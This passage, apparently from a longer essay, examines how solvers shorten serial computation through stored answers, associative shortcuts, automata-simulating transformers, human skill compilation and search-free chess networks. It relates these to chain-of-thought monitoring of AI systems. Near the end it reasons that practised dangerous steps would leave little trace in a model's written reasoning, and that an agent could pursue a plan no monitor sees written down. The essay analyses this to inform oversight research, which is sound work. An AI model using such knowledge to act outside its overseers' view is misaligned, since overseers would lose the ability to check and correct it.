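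More than 800 papers had assumed the hypothesis, according to an Anthropic estimate reported in GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Not all experts believed it, though. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi recalled being surprised by the disproof, while Ryan Williams of MIT, a prominent sceptic, felt vindicated.

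Internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved ETH on 16 October, as GeekWeek reports, and the companies announced the results ten days later. OpenAI's paper is *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false* and Anthropic's is *A 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT*. Both companies checked their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. In OpenAI's case, according to Root.cz, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, which is still enough to refute ETH. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

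2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

where O hides a constant factor. The exponent is n divided by a quantity that grows extremely slowly but without limit. As n increases, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, so no fixed δ can hold.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with a small example. The algorithm counts the switch settings that obey every rule, which also shows whether any exist. Counting is easy when the switches fall into separate groups and no rule mentions two groups, because one can count the settings for each group and multiply. Hard lists of rules don't split like this, so the algorithm alters the rules gradually by changing a number T. At T = 0 the rules are the original ones, and at certain other values the switches nearly fall into separate groups. The total follows a simple curve as T changes,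 so the algorithm can work out the curve from the values where counting is easy and use it to find the total at T = 0.

Suppose there are three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five settings obey both rules. The algorithm replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend of (1 − T) times switch 2 and T times switch 3. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the problem splits. Switches 1 and 2 have three valid settings and switch 3 has one, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. Plotted against T, the count is a straight line with a slope of −2, so moving back from T = 1 to T = 0 adds 2 and gives the correct count of 5.

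Anthropic's algorithm, as described in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), instead turns the count into one very large sum over a network of tables. It rewrites the links between tables as sums of simpler pieces, merges the tables in groups, and then repeats the process on the merged network.

Neither algorithm has any practical use. Dias and Lima traced the constants through the proof of OpenAI's sharpest bound. For lists with only a few rules per switch, the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. After improving the analysis of Anthropic's algorithm, Majdoddin estimates that its proven bound beats the best earlier methods for general 3-SAT only beyond about 2^(8.6 billion) switches. Even in the much easier case of a list with as many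 rules as switches, the threshold is about 2^420 switches, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also proves that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 switches.

The disproof therefore overturned a belief about the family, but any list of rules that a person could write down is still as hard to solve as it was before. A proof that a family is easier than people thought need not help with any particular instance, just as a proof that a family is hard would not make a particular instance hard for a solver who has the answer.

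Much of the theory survives in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is in effect the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this, and many results that assumed ETH still hold with slightly smaller exponents. Some finer distinctions are lost. For example, ETH ruled out a running time of 2^O(k) for one problem about finding connected groups in a k × k grid of points, but the older hypothesis does not. Like ETH, the older hypothesis is inferred from failed attempts to find faster algorithms, and Brunner and colleagues sensibly list still weaker hypotheses to use if it is refuted. Another conjecture, about satisfying as many rules as possible in sparse lists, was refuted along with ETH, although Majdoddin notes that neither company mentions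 this in its paper.

ETH is about total running time and sets no limit on serial depth. With enough processors, one can try every setting of 100 switches at once. Checking a setting against a few hundred rules takes about a dozen rounds of simple operations, and combining the 2^100 results in pairs takes 100 more. The task therefore needs little more than 110 elementary operations in series, far less than the depth of a small language model. It is out of reach because the circuit would need more than 10³⁰ gates. A time-lock puzzle with a 600-digit modulus is the reverse. A thousand squarings are trivial as total work, but a solver without the factors seems to have to do them one after another. The new algorithms offer no shortcut, but the belief that none exists rests, as ETH did, on nobody having found one.

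## Shortening a task with stored answers and better representations

Rivest and his colleagues designed their puzzle so that outsiders would have to do every step, but few tasks are like that. A solver can often shorten a task by storing answers in advance, or by describing the task in a way that lets more of the work run in parallel. Practice can also teach a solver which options to ignore, but these learned heuristics work differently, and the next section covers them.

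### Sixty-four shuffles of five cups

Five cups stand in a row, and someone reads out 64 shuffles. Each shuffle is an instruction for rearranging the row, such as "move the first cup to second place, the second to third and the third to first". The task is to work out where every cup ends up.

There are 120 ways to rearrange five cups, but the shuffles here come only from the 60 even ones, those that an even number of swaps can produce. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a paper on what shallow circuits can achieve, uses the same 60 to prevent a shortcut. With all 120, a solver could track whether the number of swaps was odd or even and rule out half the possible answers without following any cup. Two even shuffles in a row have the same effect as one even shuffle, so the final answer is also one of the 60.

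The obvious method is to combine the first two shuffles into one, combine the result with the third, and so on. This takes 63 combinations, which must be done in order because each one after the first uses the previous result.

A solver with spare memory can prepare a table beforehand that stores the combined effect of every possible block of four shuffles. The table has 60⁴ = 12,960,000 entries. When given 64 shuffles, the solver splits them into 16 blocks, looks up all 16 at the same time, and combines the results in sequence. This takes one round of lookups and 15 combinations, or 16 serial steps instead of 63. Each entry needs only six bits to record which of the 60 shuffles is the answer, so the table takes about 10 megabytes.

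Blocks of eight would reduce the 16 steps to eight, but the table would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would take up 126 terabytes. In general, blocks of b shuffles leave about 64/b steps and need 60^b entries, so each halving of the steps squares the number of entries. Even if a network with 27 billion weights could use all its 432 billion bits for this task, it could store a table for blocks of at most six, which would leave 11 steps.

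### Chess endings

Chess players have built much larger tables for a task where tables save far more steps. An endgame tablebase lists every position with a given number of pieces, counting the kings, and records who wins if both sides play perfectly.

The program that builds a tablebase works backwards. It starts with all the positions in which one side is checkmated, then finds the positions from which the other side can reach one of these in a single move. Next it finds the positions in which every move by the losing side leads to one of those, and so on. Each round needs the results of the round before, so the serial work happens while the program builds the tablebase, before anyone looks up a position. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by revoof on the chess site Lichess, reports that generating the first free seven-piece tablebase took five months on two machines,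 one of which had 384 processing threads and more than a terabyte of memory.

The result covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. In the longest case, the losing side can delay its opponent's winning capture for 1,034 half-moves (517 moves by each player). A program searching forward from that position would have to look more than a thousand half-moves ahead to see the capture, but with the table it needs only one or two lookups. Lichess' *Op1*, an article about a newer tablebase, explains that the server first guesses which side is winning. One lookup is enough if the guess is right. Otherwise, the server checks the same position with the sides reversed. To choose a move, it looks up all possible next positions in parallel.

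A lookup takes the same time whether the win is one move away or 500. A table's size depends mainly on how many questions it covers and very little on how much work each answer took. Seven-piece endings are therefore well suited to a table, because there are few enough of them to list and some are extremely deep. A table is a poor choice for the shuffles because there are about 6 × 10¹¹³ possible questions, each taking only 63 steps to answer.

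Even in chess, the cost rises much faster than the benefit. The storage figures below are for tables in the compact Syzygy format.

| Pieces | Positions | Storage | Longest forced win found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 1 gigabyte | Mate in 115 moves |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 gigabytes | Mate in 262 moves |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 terabytes | Mate in 549 moves |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | About 2,000 terabytes (estimate) | 584 moves to a decisive capture, promotion or mate |

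ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports that storage grows more than a hundredfold with each added piece. Between five and seven pieces, storage grew about 19,000-fold, while the longest win became less than five times as long. The eight-piece record comes from the physicist Marc Bourzutschky's search of endings without pawns, which counts moves only until a decisive capture or promotion. The seven-piece record by the same count is 517 moves, so the depth increased by 13% while the number of positions grew 90-fold. Before that search, people had speculated that some eight-piece wins would take more than 1,000 moves.

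Complete eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon", according to Lichess, but in 2025 Bourzutschky and the programmer Niklas Fiekas put a partial set online. It covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can reach the far end of the board without a capture. Only a capture can take play out of the set, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position that the builders already have, so they can leave out most other eight-piece endings. The tables take up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes) and contain only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but they cover about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in real games.

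That weakens the serial-depth argument more than the size of the full table supports it, because a model's training data will also tend to contain the most common questions.

A stored answer is still useless for a position outside the table, however similar that position is to one inside. It also answers only the exact question it was computed for. The partial eight-piece tables ignore the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so some of their longest wins are draws under that rule. If the rule changed, a search program could adapt immediately, but somebody would have to regenerate a table that accounts for it.

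### Describing changes instead of positions

The cup task has a shortcut that needs far fewer resources than any table of blocks: combining shuffles into one. Suppose the first shuffle moves the cup in place 1 to place 2, the cup in 2 to 3, and the cup in 3 to 1. The second moves the cup in 3 to 4, the cup in 4 to 5, and the cup in 5 to 3. Together they move the cup in 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 5, 5 to 3, and 3 to 1. The solver can work this out without knowing which cup is in which place.

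Combining shuffles is associative, which means that their order matters but the way the solver groups them does not. A helper can therefore combine the last two of the 64 shuffles without waiting for the first 62. In the first round, 32 helpers can each combine two neighbouring shuffles, which leaves 32. In the second round, 16 helpers combine neighbouring results in pairs, and this continues until one shuffle is left after six rounds. The job still takes 63 combinations in total (32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1), but most of them happen at the same time as others.

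| Method | Entries in the table of blocks | Serial steps |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | None | 63 |
| Blocks of four, then one at a time | 12,960,000 | 16 |
| Blocks of eight, then one at a time | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 8 |
| All 64 in one lookup | 6 × 10¹¹³ | 1 |
| Neighbours in pairs | None | 6 |

Storing answers removes a few steps here but takes a great deal of memory, while the better method removes nine-tenths of them with almost no extra resources. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in neural networks that learn to combine sequences of this general kind. The two-layer networks it studies try to combine all k items at once, which takes on the order of 2^k hidden units, or about 18 billion billion for 64 items. A network with more layers can combine neighbours in pairs, which takes on the order of log k layers.

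A solver can also use both methods together. The effect of four shuffles is one of the 60 shuffles, so the solver can reapply the table of fours to the results, going from 64 to 16 to 4 to 1 in three rounds. This is half the six rounds needed with a table of pairs, but it doesn't reduce circuit depth, which counts elementary operations rather than lookups. Picking an entry from a table means repeatedly halving the list of candidates, which takes about 12 halvings for the table of all 3,600 pairs and about 24 for the table of fours. The total is therefore about 72 with either table.

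The pairing method works only if the solver can summarise a stretch of steps briefly before knowing what came earlier. This is possible with the shuffles because any stretch of them, however long, has one of only 60 possible effects. In the time-lock puzzle, the factors of the modulus provide a short summary. Without them, a solver can summarise a thousand squarings only as one enormous exponent, which is no easier to apply than the squarings themselves.

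*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives a general rule for transformers. If b layers can carry out an associative operation once, then about b × log₂ n layers can combine n items. According to the paper, it is unclear whether this helps when the items can grow as they combine, as when multiplying matrices of whole numbers of unlimited size. If combining two shuffles took two layers, the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B would have room for 13 rounds, enough to combine 8,192 shuffles.

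### Shortcuts through finite automata

The row of cups is an example of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule that determines its next state from its current state and the next input. A light switch is an automaton with two states, and the row of cups has 60, one for each arrangement it can reach. Liu, Ash and colleagues asked in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) how many layers a transformer needs to compute an automaton's state after T inputs. They call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than T.

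Their first theorem shows that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton in log₂ T layers, rounded up, by the pairing method. Each position starts with a list of what its input does to every state. In the first layer, each position combines its list with the list one position back. In the next five layers, it combines its updated list with those 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 positions back. After these six layers, the last of 64 positions holds the combined effect of all the inputs.

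The theorem requires that the automaton not have too many states, because the network's width grows with their number. For an automaton with Q states, the construction uses 2Q + 2 numbers for each token, and the widest part of each layer has on the order of Q² units. Tracking all the cups, which have 60 possible arrangements, takes 122 numbers per token, about a tenth of the width of Gemma 3 1B. Tracking a single cup, which can be in only five places, takes 12. A task whose state takes a long description, such as everything an attacker has learned about a company's network, would be far too large for this construction unless someone found a much shorter description.

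Some automata have shortcuts whose depth does not grow with T. One example is a walker in a corridor who steps left or right on command and stays put when a wall is in the way. A solver can find the walker's final position without following every step, even though each wall changes the effect of later commands. Once the walker has touched a wall, earlier steps no longer matter, so the solver needs only to find the last contact with a wall and add up the steps since then. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for any length of corridor and any number of steps, provided the network can also take the largest of several numbers in one operation. In a four-layer network trained on this task, they found attention patterns that picked out the walls.

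Their second theorem extends constant depth to all "solvable" automata. Roughly, these are the ones that engineers could build from counters that wrap around like a clock and memory cells that an input can overwrite, with information flowing in one direction through the parts. Four cups qualify but five do not, and no fixed depth can handle five cups at every length unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Constant depth can still be large. The theorem's bound on depth grows a little faster than the square of the number of states, and its bound on width grows faster than exponentially. For sequences of practical length, pairing may well take less computation even when a constant-depth method exists. The theorem also doesn't provide a practical way to find the decomposition.

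Training still produced shortcuts. The team trained small networks modelled on GPT-2, with one to 16 layers, on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. Each network was trained on at most a few million of the more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, so it could not have memorised the answers. For every automaton, at least one network predicted more than 99% of the states correctly on new sequences of the same kind.

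One of the 19 tasks was the five-cup problem with three kinds of even shuffle. The best one-layer network got 12.5% of the arrangements right, the best four-layer network got 46.7%, and the best seven-layer network got 100%. Seven is also log₂ 100 rounded up, but the match may be partly luck. Another task used eight kinds of shuffle, not all of them even, which together can produce all 120 arrangements. Networks needed 13 layers to pass 99% on that task, although the theorem gives the same depth for both. They needed ten layers for four cups with even shuffles, although that problem is easier in theory. Liu and colleagues suggest that five cups may give the network more to learn from in each training example. These scores are also the best of 20 attempts. The median seven-layer network got only 77.2% on the first task, so a network can be deep enough for a shortcut and still fail to learn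 it.

High accuracy doesn't show that a network combines neighbours in pairs. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested for this in language models trained to follow shuffles. They ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle, copied some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. The stretch of text whose numbers they had to copy to change the answer would grow steadily from layer to layer if the model followed the shuffles one at a time, but would double at each layer if it combined them in pairs. They found the doubling pattern and no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Some models first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which is the loophole that *Ceiling of a Task* closes, and then used pairing for the rest. That variant was sometimes less reliable on long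 sequences, and chance largely determined which method a model learned.

### Where learned shortcuts fail

A shortcut can fail even on the simplest automaton, which tracks whether a light is on. The light is off at first, and each input either flips the switch or does nothing. A transformer can find the final state by adding up all the flips in parallel and checking whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 40 inputs, half of which were flips on average. Accuracy fell as the proportion of flips in the test sequences moved away from half, and it dropped sharply on sequences longer than 40.

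Their explanation is that the network can add in general but has to memorise which totals are odd. In training, the total over 40 inputs was usually close to 20, and a total of 36 almost never came up. The better representation included a small table of stored answers, and it failed on totals missing from that table. A recurrent network, which updates its record of the light after every input, doesn't need the total and made no mistakes on the same tests.

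Whether a shallow or a deeper method works better on longer inputs can depend on the task. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of a fixed length. Depending on their random starting weights, the networks learned one of two methods, both almost perfect at that length. Networks that sorted without using their second attention layer failed on longer lists, while those that used both layers kept working. But when the task was to find the smallest item, the two-layer method did worse on longer lists than the one-layer method. The sorting failures came partly from kinds of list that are rare at the training length and more common at greater lengths, so tests that resemble the training data would hardly reveal the weakness.

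Shortcuts are also harder to learn when the training data include fewer of the intermediate states. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the network the correct state after every input. When they hid most of these states, transformers did much worse on the five-cup task that can produce all 120 arrangements, while recurrent networks did as well as before. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presented similar problems as computer code, with occasional print statements that revealed the state. This format is closer to the text language models learn from, and the transformers trained on it still failed.

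As one remedy, Liu and colleagues had transformers write down the state of the light after each input, and added a bias that made them pay more attention to recent text. These networks handled unfamiliar proportions and longer sequences, but were slower than the shortcut because they went through the inputs one at a time. Without the bias, writing down the states brought no improvement on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues point out that a network can ignore what it has written and keep using the parallel shortcut. The text would then look like step-by-step working but have no effect on the answer.

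## Shortening a task through practice, in people and game programs

Building a table or finding a better representation requires somebody to know the shortcut, but practice can shorten a task even when nobody does. A strong chess player may immediately see a good move that once would have taken slow calculation to find, without being able to explain how. Psychologists studied this change in people long before it became a concern in language models, and game programs later let researchers measure it in neural networks.

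### From instructions to habits

Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, called the change "knowledge compilation". His theory describes a skill as a set of if-then rules, and each use of a rule counts as one step of thought. Beginners have facts about the task, such as a textbook's instructions, and general rules for following instructions, but no rules yet for the task itself. They must fetch each fact, hold it in mind and work out what to do with it, which is flexible but slow.

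Two processes then shorten the work. Composition merges rules that a person uses one after another into a single rule with the same effect. Proceduralization writes a fact into a rule, so that the person no longer has to recall it. Anderson's example is dialling Mary's telephone number, 432-2815. At first, one rule finds and dials the first digit, and another finds and dials whichever digit comes next. Composition turns these into a rule that dials two digits, and proceduralization fills in the digits 4 and 3. With enough repetition, the person ends up with a single rule that dials all of 432-2815 but, unlike the original rules, can't dial any other number.

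If each round of composition merged all the rules in pairs, a procedure with 64 steps would shrink to one step after six rounds. In Anderson's theory, working memory limits this merging. A merged rule has more conditions than the rules it came from, and a person can use it only while holding all of them in mind. Proceduralization removes some conditions, but the rest still accumulate as rules merge.

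Anderson recorded a geometry student thinking aloud while learning the rule that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem that needed it, the student reread the rule, repeated parts of it and matched the sides and angles one at a time, sometimes losing track. Four problems later, the student picked the right rule, in the student's words, "right off the top of my head". Anderson notes that the student was faster, applied the rule all at once, and no longer recited it.

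The student stopped reciting, which is the closest human parallel to the compilation objection. Someone listening to the first attempt could have followed the reasoning, but on the later one would have heard little more than the conclusion. This is only one student, but Anderson notes that psychologists had seen the talking disappear with practice in a wide range of skills.

### When memory outruns calculation

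In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, Logan (1988) proposed that practice can shorten a task without changing the step-by-step method. Each time people solve a problem, they store a memory of that occasion. When the problem comes up again, the method races against all the stored memories, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. Children who add by counting eventually remember the sums of single digits, which they can recall faster than they can work them out by counting.

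Memory eventually becomes faster than the method because each encounter with a problem adds another memory that could be retrieved first. Logan simulated races between the two in which the method averaged 350, 400 or 450 milliseconds. In half of the simulations, retrieving a single memory averaged 500 milliseconds, slower than any version of the method. Yet by the 32nd encounter with a problem, memory won 76% of these races, because the fastest of 31 retrievals is usually much faster than a typical one. When a retrieval averaged 400 milliseconds, memory won 93%.

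The theory predicts that the time to do a task after N rounds of practice is

time = a + b × N^(−c)

The fastest possible time is a, the amount by which practice can shorten the starting time is b, and the rate of learning is c. If c is 0.3, about the value for both of Logan's simulated memory processes, each doubling of practice cuts the remaining time above a by 19%. Psychologists had found curves of this shape for skills from rolling cigars to proving theorems.

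The psychologist Timothy Rickard later tested the theory with invented arithmetic problems. People had switched entirely from calculation to memory by about the 60th time they saw each problem. However, the curve fitted only within each strategy, not across the switch, which counts against Logan's version of the race. The learning was also highly specific to the practised problems, and Logan likewise found little benefit for new items. If all practice worked this way, it would slowly build a lookup table, and a solver would still have to calculate the answer to a new problem.

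### What chess players recognise

Chess players do better than that, because recognition helps them in positions they have never seen. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but spend their time on better ones. To find out why, Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds and asked them to rebuild each one from memory. With 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four.

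When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. In later experiments, strong players kept some advantage on random boards, but a much smaller one.

Chase and Simon's explanation is that masters see familiar groups of pieces, called chunks. If short-term memory has room for about five items, and each item is a chunk of four or five pieces, a master can remember 20 or more pieces. Chunks are also more useful than stored positions, because they help a master recall positions that are new as a whole. In another test with nine positions from master games, the master recognised four of the games but recalled those positions hardly better than the others (83% of pieces against 79%).

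According to Chase and Simon, the player finds good moves through this rapid perception and then examines them by calculation. Chunks save steps mainly by ruling out most alternatives before the calculation starts.

### How much experts lose when they have less time

If strong chess players relied almost entirely on recognition, they would play almost as well with less time. The psychologists Christopher Chabris and E. S. Hearst tested this in 2003 by comparing slow and rapid games played by 23 grandmasters, in a study that Chabris summarises in *Selected Publications*. Players had about three minutes per move in the slow games and less than 30 seconds in the rapid ones. A chess program checked hundreds of games for blunders, generally defined as moves at least one and a half pawns worse than the program's own choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85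 in rapid games. Chabris and Hearst considered this a substantial increase and concluded that recognition and calculation both seem important.

Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Thinking time had fallen more than sixfold, but blunders had risen by only 36.5%, and Gobet argued that the increase should have been much larger if calculation were the key to chess skill. He also objected that counting blunders misses the small errors that decide many games between top players, and that nobody can call the increase large or small without knowing how often weaker players blunder.

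I think the figures fit either view. A grandmaster can calculate a good deal in half a minute, so the study compares more calculation with less and provides little evidence about what recognition can do by itself.

Faster games come closer to a test of recognition. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied blitz tournaments, where players have five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings. But van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, found that skill differences predict the winner less well in faster games, both online and in world championship matches. They concluded that slow thinking is at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. Both findings can be true, because blitz could narrow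 the gaps between players while still ranking them in nearly the usual order.

There was a similar dispute over how much Garry Kasparov's play weakened when he faced several strong opponents at once and so had little time for each move. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that his rating was only slightly lower under these conditions. Van Harreveld and colleagues reply that the difference was about 100 points, enough at the time to move him from first in the world to around tenth.

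Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, compared two positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times on Lichess. In one, the move that looks best at first glance is best, while in the other, looking further ahead reveals a better move that raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. In the second position, strong players already chose quite good moves in the fastest games and improved somewhat with more time, while weaker players improved much more. Kuperwajs and colleagues also cite an experiment with a simpler board game in which people planned further ahead as they became more expert. Practice therefore reduces the calculation needed to reach a given standard, but experts still calculate.

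### Training a network on the results of search

Game programs make the trade-off easier to measure, because a programmer can turn the calculation off. A conventional chess engine searches by trying moves, replies and further moves, and judging the positions they lead to. Amortization means doing this work once, during training, so that a network can give the result immediately whenever a position comes up.

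Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, did this with 10 million human games. They had Stockfish 16, one of the strongest engines, rate every legal move in every position, taking 50 milliseconds for each. The resulting 15.3 billion ratings would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict a rating from the position and the move alone. To play, the network rates all the legal moves, usually about 30, and the program picks the one with the highest rating without trying out any sequence of moves.

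The largest network had 16 layers, a width of 1,024 and an input of 79 tokens. Redwood's approximate formula gives it a serial depth of

16 × (4 × 10 + 7 + 17) = 1,024

This is about half the figure for Gemma 3 1B, and choosing the best of 30 ratings adds only a few operations. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess, though its human opponents had little time to think either. Its rating against other programs was 2299.

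The network got every move right in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, though only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. Memorised answers can't explain this, so the network must have learned something that carries over to new positions.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two programs that learned by playing against themselves. Both normally combine a network with a search, which explores lines of play, called simulations, and uses the network to judge the resulting positions.

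| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million parameters | None | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 136 million parameters | None | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
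| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Without any search, Leela's network came within 52 points of AlphaZero using 400 simulations, and it solved slightly more puzzles. A better network had replaced nearly all of that search. The two programs differ in other ways, and Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between engines. Still, the result illustrates the compilation objection, because someone who measured AlphaZero and concluded that play at this level requires hundreds of simulations would have been wrong about Leela.

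But search helped the better network almost as much as the worse one, adding 478 points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 440 points higher than an opponent should score about 93%. Compilation can therefore let a network reach a fixed level of play in a single pass, without search, but a player who has to beat the strongest available opponent will still want to search, because the opponent can have a better network too.

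Making the network larger brought diminishing returns. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, while roughly doubling it from there added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues couldn't close the gap to Stockfish, and suggest that doing so might take a different architecture or better training rather than a larger network. These results are from 2024, and Leela's higher score without search already showed that 2299 was not the limit.

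### Recognition or hidden search?

A network that plays without an outer search may still search inside its layers. It could follow several lines of play in parallel and compare the results before it produces a rating. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that their network learned an approximate version of Stockfish's evaluations, which depend on search. This conclusion describes the network's output and leaves open whether the network produces it by looking ahead or by recognising patterns.

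*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) gives an example that is just as ambiguous. Its network, CF-240M, finds a famous plan from a game in which the English grandmaster Nigel Short walked his king up the board. A person would probably need to see several moves ahead to find this plan. But the network chooses one move at a time, and each step of the king's walk gives it a new position. It needs only to recognise the next good step each time, and may never represent the whole plan.

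The distinction between hidden search and recognition makes no immediate difference to someone monitoring the network, since both fit into a forward pass and leave no text. It matters more for predicting what the next network can do. Hidden search uses serial depth, so a limit on d also limits how far ahead the network can look along any one line, but recognition can keep improving with more training at the same depth.

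### What successful practice requires

Logan found that practice helps less when the task varies. In one experiment, some people always judged whether a string of letters was a word, while others alternated between that question and whether they could pronounce the string. The first group gained more from seeing the same strings again. The second group remembered just as well how often they had seen each string, but their memories were less useful because the question kept changing. Logan concludes that people develop automatic responses only in a consistent environment, where what worked before will work again.

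The benefit of practice can even depend on the direction of the task. *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) describes a study of people learning the programming language Lisp. Some practised working out what code would produce, while others practised writing code to produce a given result. Each group was much better at the task it had practised, although a later study found some transfer to the other task.

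Chess suits practice almost perfectly because the rules never change, positions share many features, and Stockfish can rate a move in a fraction of a second. Yet the transformers in the study by Ruoss and colleagues had trouble with draws by repetition, which happen when the same position occurs three times. The models' input described only the current board, not the earlier moves, so practice could not teach them to spot a repetition, and the researchers had to add a workaround.

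It is less clear how far practice carries over to unusual positions. Monroe and the Leela team show CF-240M handling a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break through. The network finds the only move that saves the game and correctly rates the position as a draw. In another position, it plans to trap a rook, but not if one pawn is missing, because the trap would then fail. So the network is sensitive to small details that change the right plan. But its developers picked these examples, which don't show how often it fails. People's chunks also have limits. Players recall a position less well when it is mirrored, which suggests that chunks record where pieces stand as well as how they relate to each other.

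### How far the comparison extends to open-ended planning

Compilation is harder for tasks like running a research project or a long negotiation than for chess. A chess position fits into 77 tokens with no hidden information, and the network has only about 30 moves to rate. A planner in the outside world usually has incomplete information and has to think of possible actions before comparing them. Feedback is also much slower. If each rating in the chess data had taken an hour instead of 50 milliseconds, the full set would have taken 1.7 million years of processing time. A learner might need far fewer examples if it learned more from each, but skill at planning may not become automatic as easily as skill at chess.

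However, a new plan can consist of familiar parts. A software engineer who has never built a particular system may still have written hundreds of functions like the ones it needs, and can quickly test each new one. Under Anderson's theory, such parts would become single steps while the engineer still works out how to combine them. An AI system's chain of thought would then cover the unfamiliar decisions but include little about the routine ones. A monitor would therefore miss more if the system had practised the dangerous part of the plan.

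A system can also act well over a long period without working out a long plan, as in chess. Ruoss and colleagues' network computes each move afresh from the current board, which records the progress made so far. An AI agent that works on files or websites can use them in much the same way. The whole project could take far more than d serial steps, even though each choice of action fits into a single forward pass. A monitor would still see every action, but might find no written account of where the actions were leading.

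## Which tasks no amount of knowledge can shorten

Stored answers, better representations and practice all shorten a task by building something into the solver beforehand, so the strongest reply to the compilation objection is a proof that holds no matter what is built in. A network's weights are constants in a circuit, so if no circuit of a certain depth and size can do a task, no network of that depth and size can do it in one forward pass, whatever it has learned. In the earlier notation, s(T, K) exceeds d for every K that fits into the network.

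Theorists call such proofs lower bounds. They have found some for very simple tasks, but most of these either apply to circuits weaker than a transformer or depend on an unproved assumption.

### Sorting problems by depth

Complexity theorists group problem families by the circuits that can solve them. In each class below, the number of gates grows polynomially with n, the length of the question. The classes differ in what a single gate can do and in how the depth grows with n.

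| Class | Gates | Depth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Fixed | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Fixed | Multiplying, sorting |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Proportional to log n | Following shuffles of five cups |
| P | The same as NC1 | No limit except the number of gates | Finding the output of any given circuit |

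A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and adding inputs with constant values can change that threshold to any number. This lets a circuit count. The light from the previous examples has 1,000 inputs that each flip it or do nothing. Following the inputs in order takes 999 steps, and combining them in pairs takes ten rounds, but a circuit with majority gates needs only three layers. In the first layer, 1,000 gates work at the same time, and gate k outputs 1 if there were at least k flips. In the second layer, one gate for each odd k checks that there were at least k flips but not k + 1. The third layer outputs 1 if any of those gates does, because the number of flips is then odd.

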